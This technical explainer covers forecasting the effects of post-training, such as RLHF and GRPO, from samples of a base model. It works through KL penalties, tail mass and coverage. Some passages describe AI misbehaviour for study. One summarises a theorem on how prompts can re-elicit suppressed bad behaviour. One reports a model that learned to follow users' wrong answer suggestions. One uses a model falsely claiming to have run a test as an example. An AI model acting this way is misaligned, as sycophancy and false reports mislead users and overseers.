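# Forecasting how far post-training can change a language model from samples of the base model

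## What a base model is and what post-training does to it

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. During pretraining, its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and code, after which it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training is all the later training that changes the model's behaviour, and it produces the assistants, reasoners and agents that people use. Before post-training, researchers can sample thousands of responses from the base model and examine them. Predicting the effects of post-training from these samples is an active research problem, partly because post-training is so expensive and partly because it can change behaviour unintentionally.

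In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert shows the difference between a base model and a post-trained one with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, fills in George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list of officeholders might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gives Bush's name in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models contain the fact, but post-training has changed which continuation is likely.

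### Sampling from a base model

For a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A base model assigns some probability to every possible continuation, usually a tiny one. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Because any particular proof or essay is this unlikely, it is more useful to measure the total probability of all responses that share some property, such as ending in the right answer. When the property is rare, this total is called its tail mass.

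To sample a response, a program draws the first token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, draws the next one, and continues until the response ends. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into roughly 0.99 and 0.01. At temperature 0, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same text. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, which makes unusual responses more likely.

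The best temperature depends on the purpose. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a code-writing model with 679 million parameters did best at 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, because variety helps when only one of many attempts needs to succeed. For a forecaster, a rate measured at temperature 0.2 is a poor guide to a training run that samples at temperature 1.

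The wording around a question can matter even more. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B five sets of mathematics problems in several formats. Its average score was 0.0% with a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for reasoning inside special tags, 26.5% with Alibaba's own template, and 38.2% with the question alone. What a base model does therefore always depends on the prompt format.

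These results also cast some doubt on the label "base model". Without any template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every question instead of just continuing the text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise traces the models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic text in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate in the comparison and came closest to a pure text predictor. Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen2.5, so some of its findings about base models concern models that had probably already been trained on the kind of data used in post-training.

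### Fine-tuning, human preferences and automatic checks

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. Training minimises the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each example response. The examples come from people or other models, so SFT can raise the probability of text that the base model would almost never write.

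In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, is trained on these choices to give each response a score r, such that response A beats response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model then scores the language model's own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores only approximate human judgement, so too much training on them can produce verbose or flattering responses that people do not want. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much of the research in this area as the study of how to use a "KL budget",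 named after KL divergence, the penalty's measure of distance from the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This check does not become less accurate as the model drifts, so some developers of reasoning models drop the penalty on drift.

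Developers combine these methods, and the combinations have changed quickly. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, went through SFT on about 10,000 examples, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, was trained mainly with large-scale RLVR. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for different fields, then using them as teachers for a single final model, which learns from how they score its outputs.

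For forecasting, the most important difference between the methods is where the training text comes from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classifies them in this way: SFT uses a fixed outside dataset, while online reinforcement learning uses whatever the current model writes. Samples from a base model are therefore a preview of the data that reinforcement learning will work on in its first steps, provided that it starts directly from the base model. They contain no such preview of an SFT dataset. (Some researchers hold that this matters little, because post-training of any kind only surfaces knowledge that the model already has.)

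### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base without prior SFT, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This model is a convenient case to follow through a single step.

The step begins with 32 questions. The model writes 16 attempts at each of them at temperature 1, which makes 512 attempts. A rule-based program gives every attempt a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the rewards in a group of G attempts are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

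Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose, leaving the tags aside, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt in the group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1, so training reinforces each correct attempt much less strongly than when only one is correct.

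Finally, the algorithm updates the model's weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. Most versions limit how much one update can change a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* therefore raises the limit on increases to 28%. The next step starts from the updated model, with new questions and new attempts.

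If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however close some attempts came. The same is true if all 16 succeed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes one exception, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but this carries no information about how to solve the question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 19% when p is 10% and 85% when p is 1%.

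DAPO discards such groups and draws more questions until the batch is full. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the hardest questions are among the most likely to drop out, and proposes giving them more attempts instead. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many attempts each question will get in the planned training.

### Three meanings of "how far"

"How far post-training moves a model" can mean the change in a behaviour's rate, the change in success at a task, or the distance between two probability distributions.

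A behaviour's rate is the share of responses that show it. One can measure it for any behaviour that can be scored, whether or not training rewards that behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) rewarded several small models for producing one particular film quotation and counted how often it appeared in 10,000 samples before and after training. The rate rose from 3.52% to 99.9% for Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.48% to 10% for Qwen3-1.7B.

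Task success is usually a matter of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. (Estimating this from a limited number of samples takes a correction.) Chen and colleagues show one programming problem that their model solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, but its pass@100 is about 39%. A change in "success" can therefore look very different depending on k. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

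The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). With π for the post-trained model and π₀ for the base model, the divergence on a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y ~ π of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

KL divergence measures how much higher a response's log-probability is under the post-trained model than under the base model, averaged over responses sampled from the post-trained model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

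Task success and KL divergence do not always change together. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME from near 0% to 50%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a DAPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B with its base model, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and found that the two distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions. With SimpleRL, a more constrained training method, the figure was above 98%. A small number of changed choices can evidently decide whether a long solution succeeds. A model could also have a large KL divergence from its base model because it adopted a new style, while solving exactly the same problems.

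### The forecasting question

A forecaster has n samples from a base model, generated from known prompts at a known temperature, and a description of the planned training: its prompts, its example responses or reward, the number of attempts and steps, and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training starts, what can the forecaster predict about the rate of a behaviour, the success at a task or the KL divergence at the end of training?

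Lambert (2026), in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, presents estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share of post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, while that of pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. At that scale, a cheap test that picks out the more promising base model, or rules out a hopeless run, could save developers a good deal of money. Liu and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind, measuring pass@8 on mathematics questions for each of their base models, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never samples a correct answer. They concluded that all of the models were ready for training.

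Safety evaluators worry more about behavior the reward doesn't measure. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small, already instruction-tuned Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included the user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Evaluators would like to predict such a change early enough to alter the prompts or the reward.

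A base model might show a behaviour once in 10,000 samples, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem or a false claim to have run a test. Someone who reads 1,000 samples has about a 90% chance of seeing no instance, and someone who reads 10,000 still has a 37% chance of seeing none. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps and produced more than five million attempts. If the false claim could occur on any prompt, it would have appeared about 500 times in that run even if its rate never rose, and training could have acted on it each time. The proof would have had far fewer chances to appear, because it answers only one question. The run went through its set of questions 1.6 times, so a given question received about 26 attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of them contained the proof would have been roughly one in 400.

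## How a behaviour's starting probability limits what reweighting can do

If a base model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 samples, that proof has a starting probability of 0.0001. To make it the usual answer, training must shift probability to it from the model's other possible outputs. If training only reweights the base model's outputs, one can calculate exactly how large this shift must be and how many samples it takes to find the proof. Real training does more than reweight, but this calculation underlies most arguments that the base model limits what post-training can achieve.

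### The exponential formula

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty searches for the distribution π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and β is the price of each nat of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution for a single prompt:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

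Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

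β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is π\*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the same fact to show that π\* is the closest distribution to the base model, in KL divergence, among all those with the same average reward. Control theorists already knew the formula in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

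Now suppose that the reward is 1 for responses that show some behaviour and 0 for all others, and that the base model shows it with probability p. Adding up the formula over both groups gives the new probability q:

q / (1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/β), whatever its starting probability. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which raises a behaviour that starts at 10% to 45%, but one that starts at 0.01% to only 0.07%.

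Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that reweighting multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, so the mix among correct responses does not change. If nine tenths of a base model's correct solutions use algebra and one tenth use geometry, pure reweighting keeps that ratio, and a forecaster could estimate it directly from the samples. A trait that the reward ignores changes in frequency only to the extent that it is more or less common among correct responses than among all responses. Repeating the process does not change the mix either, because several rounds of penalised training, each starting from the previous round's model, have the same result as one round with a different reward scale (*Potential emergence in LLM agents*, 2026).

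GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this division changes the odds factor to exp(1/(βs)), where s is the standard deviation under the current model. For a behaviour with probability 0.0001, s is 0.01, so the exponent is 100 times larger than without the division. The analysis assumes that each round uses the exact success rate and reaches its optimum with no limit on update size. At this success rate, 99.8% of groups in a real run with 16 attempts per question would contain no success to reinforce.

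### The price in nats and the price in samples

The KL divergence between a trained model and its base has three parts: the change in the behaviour's total probability, the changes among responses that show it, and the changes among those that do not. Pure reweighting keeps the last two at zero. The least divergence that can raise a behaviour from p to q is therefore

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

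For the proof, let p be 0.0001 and q be 0.9. The first term is 0.9 × ln 9,000, or 8.19, and the second is −0.23, so the minimum is about 7.96 nats. The odds rise from about 1:10,000 to 9:1, a factor of about 90,000. Since ln 90,000 is 11.4, β must be about 1/11.4, or 0.088.

A simpler way to get a better response is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its success rate here is the base model's pass@n, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 90% chance of getting the proof takes about 23,000 samples. Researchers long used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, which gives 9.04 nats for that many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression is only an upper bound. In their example of two equally likely outputs, one of them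 preferred, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

In the proof example the true figure is 7.96 nats, the same as for reweighting. With a yes/no reward, best-of-n returns a random correct response whenever it has drawn one. Like reweighting, this preserves the mix of correct responses, so the two methods produce the same distribution at equal success rates. With graded rewards they can differ, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found best-of-n close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence in tests on safety and summarisation.

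The two prices grow very differently as the behaviour becomes rarer:

| Starting probability | Least KL to reach 90% | β needed | Samples for best-of-n to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.82 nats | 0.147 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 7.96 nats | 0.088 | 23,000 |
| 0.000001 | 12.11 nats | 0.062 | 2.3 million |
| 0.00000001 | 16.25 nats | 0.049 | 230 million |

If a behaviour is a hundred times rarer in the base model, the divergence rises by about 4 nats, but finding the behaviour takes 100 times as many samples. This is because the divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the behaviour's starting probability, while the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p.

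Eight nats is a small change, only 0.008 nats per token over a proof of 1,000 tokens. But a training algorithm can reinforce the proof only after sampling it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes this precise for methods that train on a fixed set of base-model samples, weighted to imitate the target distribution. In the proof example, 23,000 base samples are only as useful as about three samples from the target, because just two or three of them contain the proof. Further passes over the same data cannot add a proof that is missing from it. Training that keeps sampling from the updated model can speed up after its first success, but it still has to find that success. Theorems on the number of reward checks also contain a 1/p term.

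### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

The same formula describes training against a behaviour, which lowers the behaviour's rate but not to zero for any positive β. Suppose a base model gives harmful replies 10% of the time and each one lowers the reward by one point. At β = 0.088, training divides the odds of a harmful reply by about 90,000, leaving a rate of roughly one in 800,000.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this remainder matters, because some prompt can make the behaviour likely again. In their framework every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They assume that the probability of any text can be written as

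P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small but positive weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. They also assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Finally, on text from P₋, the two components' predictions of the next sentence must differ by more than d nats on average, however long the text is. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

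(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

The prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text, and it can multiply the odds of P₋ much as a reward would. The prompt length needed to elicit the behaviour depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so suppressing the behaviour gives little protection. Cutting α from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million adds 9.2/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated d at 5 to 20 for Llama models, which makes the addition less than two sentences.

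The paper's abstract extends this conclusion to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem relies on the much stronger assumption that the model's distribution has a component that is bad after every prompt. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence at random 1% of the time has no such component, so the theorem does not apply, and no prompt can make bad sentences more common. The theorem also does not cover a model that can slip into a bad character and then recover, unless some other part of its distribution never recovers.

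Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is only one way to model a language model, and that nobody can extract the components from a real one. In their experiments they used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, fine-tuned to behave badly, in place of P₋. The original chat model's behaviour deteriorated with longer prompts roughly as the theory predicted, so the mixture seems a fair approximation for at least the behaviours they tried. They also estimated that d was about five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained version. If that holds generally, post-training makes bad behaviour rarer in ordinary samples but easier to separate from the rest, and a low rate in samples would be a poor guide to how easily the behaviour returns.

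### Strict support and effective support

A language model's last layer, the softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The base model's strict support, meaning all outputs of non-zero probability, therefore includes even correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. People often conclude from the tail-mass argument that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model anything its base model could not already produce, but taken literally, this claim rules out nothing.

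A more useful notion is effective support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear in the number of samples we can draw. The set depends on that number. The proof, at a probability of 0.0001, has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. *SAGE* (2026) presents a theorem that standard RLVR cannot bring correct responses into effective support from outside it. As a general claim, this conflicts with the odds formula, since training at β = 0.088 raises the proof's probability from 0.0001, where 100 samples would probably miss it, to 0.9. To hold, the theorem would have to assume a limit on how far the odds can rise or on how many attempts the run can make.

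Many RLVR runs also have no KL penalty. When β is zero, the formula no longer has a single optimum. Any distribution over the highest-reward responses is optimal, including one that always repeats the same response. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse", and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the reward objective, which the penalty only counteracts. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the mix of correct solutions will stay the same. However, a run without a penalty still ends at some divergence from the base model, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training at the same divergence. An estimate of the final divergence can therefore partly replace β.

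### Updates that spread between prompts

Real models depart from the formula mainly because they use the same weights for every prompt, while the formula treats each prompt separately. Training on easier theorems might raise the probability of the hard proof from 0.0001 to 0.01 before the model has ever found it, which would cut the expected number of attempts needed to find it by a factor of 100. A forecaster could not predict this increase from samples for the hard theorem alone.

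Updates can also spread harmfully. Wu and colleagues show that pure reweighting never lowers pass@k for any k. They then compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model from NVIDIA's long RLVR runs, with its starting point, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned. With budgets of at least 1,024 samples per question, the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, since a rare success may appear in one set of samples but not another, but it does not readily explain why the losses so outnumber the gains.

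The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues also fits the formula poorly. The odds of the quotation rose by a factor of more than 10,000 in Qwen2-7B and about 23 in Qwen3-1.7B. Under the formula, the odds would have risen by the same factor in both models if they had been trained to the optimum with the same β and reward.

Sharing weights across questions does not guarantee that training will improve answers to hard ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied a simplified linear language model without a KL penalty. In their experiments, when training rewarded only complete answers, the model's chance of success stayed near zero on questions where the base model almost never succeeded. It rose when training also rewarded correct partial answers, which are much easier to find. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step proof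 right 40% of the time, it has a probability of about 0.0001 of getting the whole proof right and needs about 10,000 attempts to find it. If every step is checked before the next, it needs about 25 attempts at single steps.

Other behaviours may also earn the same reward as a rare one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. In this setting, training strengthens correct reasoning if the base model chooses the correct step often enough, and otherwise it can strengthen faulty reasoning. The forecaster therefore needs the base model's probabilities of both correct and faulty reasoning.

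### What the arithmetic does bound

The minimum KL divergence depends only on the two distributions, so it applies to any training method, including SFT and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If a trained model is 2 nats from its base on some prompt, a behaviour that started at a probability of 0.0001 cannot exceed about 28% on that prompt. This limit matters for short responses and light training. In long responses, small changes per token can add up to enough divergence to remove it. For example, 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens makes 10 nats, and 9.21 nats are enough to take the behaviour from 0.0001 to certainty.

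In long reasoning runs, the search is therefore usually the tighter limit. This limit depends on the current model, so the base model's p determines how many samples the search needs at the start of training, and updates from other prompts can later raise or lower that number. The limit also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a base model succeeds in 1% of its attempts on a set of 100 questions. If it always solves one question and never solves the others, GRPO gets no training signal. If it solves each question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a success.

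## Why coverage predicts post-training better than average loss

A success rate averaged over 100 questions doesn't show whether a base model can find an answer to each of them. Average loss, which developers usually watch during pretraining, has the same weakness. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to held-out text. Some of it is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest, called the excess loss, is the KL divergence between the distribution that produced the text and the model's distribution. Two models can have the same excess loss and still need very different numbers of samples to find good responses.

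### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that tells such models apart. Let T be a target distribution that writes good responses, and π₀ the base model. The coverage profile at level N is

Cov_N = probability that T(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random prompt and y a response drawn from T. It is the share of good responses that the base model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this same ratio, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is very large.

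Suppose every prompt has exactly one good response. Model A always gives it on half the prompts, but on the other half gives it a probability of only e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Model B gives it a probability of e⁻⁵, about 1 in 148, on every prompt. Both have 5 nats of excess loss. At N = 1,000, A leaves half of the good responses uncovered and B leaves none. At N = 100, A still leaves half uncovered, but B leaves all of them. Which model is better therefore depends on how many samples one can afford:

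| Attempts per prompt | Prompts solved by A | Prompts solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 50.2% | 49.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.2% | 99.9% |

B has the worst possible coverage at N = 100 but still solves 49% of prompts in 100 attempts, so N is best read as an order of magnitude.

With 16 attempts per question, A has the higher pass@16 but gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Every attempt succeeds in half of A's groups, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the other groups contain a success. With B, about 10% of groups contain a success. The relevant N for a training run is therefore closer to the total number of attempts per question than to the group size.

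### Coverage and best-of-N

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. If Cov_M is at most one half at some level M, then 2M × ln(1/ε) samples bring the expected reward to within Cov_M + ε of the target's. For model B, every response is covered at M = 149, so about 1,370 samples guarantee a 99% success rate, although only about 680 are actually needed.

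They also prove a converse. For any base model, target and N, some reward makes best-of-N fall short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward given only to responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the base model than under the target. The target produces such a response with probability Cov_2N, so each base model sample is one with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), and N samples include one with probability at most Cov_2N/2.

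Coverage is thus necessary only in the sense that a model with poor coverage will do badly under at least one reward, though not necessarily under every reward. A base model that writes correct proofs in a different notation from the target's could have very poor coverage and still satisfy a proof checker. For tasks where only the final answer counts, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of answers instead of whole responses. This can reduce the uncovered share but not increase it.

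Computing the coverage profile of a real model requires the target's probabilities, which are usually unavailable. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k at large k as a substitute, which a forecaster can estimate from samples.

### How next-token training improves coverage

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. For any N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

but the guarantee is weak. With 5 nats of excess loss and N = 1,000, it allows up to 85% of good responses to be uncovered, and bringing that down to 10% takes an N of about 10²². Five nats is also not much for a long response, so judged by this bound alone, sampling long solutions would look hopeless.

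In practice, coverage can be much better than the loss implies, because omitting even rare responses can raise the loss greatly. For example, if one good response in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, a training set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the unusual kind a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the uncovered share is only 0.0001 at every N.

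Chen and colleagues extend this to any model that maximises the likelihood of its training data. If a model gives a training example at least N times less probability than the true distribution does, its loss on that example is at least ln N nats higher. To remain the best fit, the model would have to make up these losses on other examples, but with enough data no model can fit much better overall than the true distribution does. The best-fitting model therefore cannot leave many examples uncovered. Part of the resulting bound on the uncovered share shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N. The bound does not depend explicitly on response length, whereas excess loss can grow in proportion to length.

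The theorem assumes that the true distribution is among those the model can represent, and that training finds the best fit. Neither is certain in practice. For a simple linear model, the same paper shows that one pass of ordinary gradient descent over the data can leave an uncovered share that does grow with length. Limiting the size of each update by normalising the gradient removes the problem. Chen and colleagues suspect that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, has a similar effect, but have not proved it.

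Their experiments use small transformers that learn to find paths through graphs. In one, 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% required the opposite rule, and the clue to which rule applied was too hard for the model to learn. KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model gave less probability to paths that followed the rarer rule. Coverage predicted a checkpoint's pass@N better than KL divergence did at larger N, and about equally well at small N.

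A model that cannot tell the graphs apart minimises its loss by giving the common rule's path a probability of 0.9 and the other path 0.1. Its excess loss is then 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. But with 12 attempts per graph, the even split solves 99.98% of graphs, compared with 97.2% for the lower-loss model.

In a second experiment, with paths of different lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length while the uncovered share at N = 16 stayed the same. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to show these effects, so the experiments show that loss and coverage need not change together, but not how often this happens in real pretraining.

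Malladi and colleagues provide some evidence from a full-sized model. During SFT of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, their method skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen most since the start, which concentrates training on examples to which the model still assigns low probability. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, this gave a lower pass@1 than ordinary SFT (51.4% against 53.0%) but a higher pass@16 (78.8% against 74.7%). The largest gain in pass@16 on any coding benchmark was 17 percentage points, while one mathematics benchmark showed no gain. GRPO runs that started from the new checkpoints reached a pass@1 up to 3.9 points higher than those that started from ordinary SFT. Because they changed the training deliberately, their results are better evidence for coverage than a correlation across unrelated models would be, but the results concern models after SFT, not base models.

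### What cleverer exploration can save

Best-of-N draws N responses independently and keeps the best one. A reinforcement learning algorithm could instead use earlier rewards to choose what to try next. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask whether this removes the need for coverage. They count the responses an algorithm samples separately from the rewards it requests.

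One measure of coverage is the largest ratio, over all responses, between the probability under the optimal model with a KL penalty of strength β and the probability under the base model. If training should raise a proof's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9, the ratio for that proof is 9,000. Some algorithms can learn from a number of rewards that does not depend on the largest ratio. But if the model has enough features, the number of samples any algorithm must draw in the worst case grows in proportion to that ratio, up to a ceiling that is exponential in 1/β. An algorithm can avoid this only by requesting rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

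The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm may sample from the base model or from any model it can make by changing the weights of the last layer. Only weights that point in nearly the right direction make the hidden response likely, and the algorithm gets no information about that direction until it samples the response. It can either try directions at random, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

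Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the base model but requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. This would help a great deal if each reward required an expert's time or a slow experiment, but much less in RLVR when most of the compute goes to sampling rather than to the automatic check.

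### Outcome rewards and step-by-step rewards

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu calculate how many reward checks policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, need. In their linear language model, only the last layer is trained. Each possible next token has a fixed list of features, and training adjusts the weights that turn these features into a score. Each prompt has one correct response, made of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. They assume that some set of weights, scaled to length 1, scores every correct next token above all the alternatives by a margin of at least γ.

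Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α. One version of policy gradient then brings the expected error down to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. For each prompt, the algorithm first tries the current model. If that attempt fails, it draws more responses, each with equal chance from the base model or uniformly at random, until it finds the correct one or reaches a set limit. It has to learn from roughly 1/γ² failures, and each costs up to about 1/α checks. The 1/ε term comes from checking the current model's own attempts on enough prompts to bring the error down to ε. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better.

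Because α varies between prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, Q(ε), as the probability that the base model's chance of giving the correct response falls below on a share ε of prompts. Training can fail on roughly that share of prompts and still reach an average error of ε, so 1/Q(ε) replaces 1/α in the formula. When each prompt has one correct response, Q(ε) inverts the coverage profile, since Cov_N gives the share of prompts below a given probability and Q(ε) gives the probability for a given share. For a target error of 10%, 1/Q(ε) is about 22,000 for model A and 148 for model B.

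If the base model does no better than random guessing on more than a share ε of prompts, Q(ε) falls to about 1/Vᴸ. One experiment used a vocabulary of V = 32 tokens and responses of L = 128 tokens, which makes this probability about 10⁻¹⁹³. With rewards only for complete responses, the number of checks needed can therefore grow exponentially with response length.

Better pretraining does not avoid the problem in the worst case. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, every pretraining method can leave Q(ε) at the level of guessing. With somewhat more, supervised training alone reaches an error of ε. In this setting, outcome rewards have little room to improve on the base model's average error. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME suggests that real models and tasks can be far from this worst case, with many questions that the base model answers correctly only occasionally.

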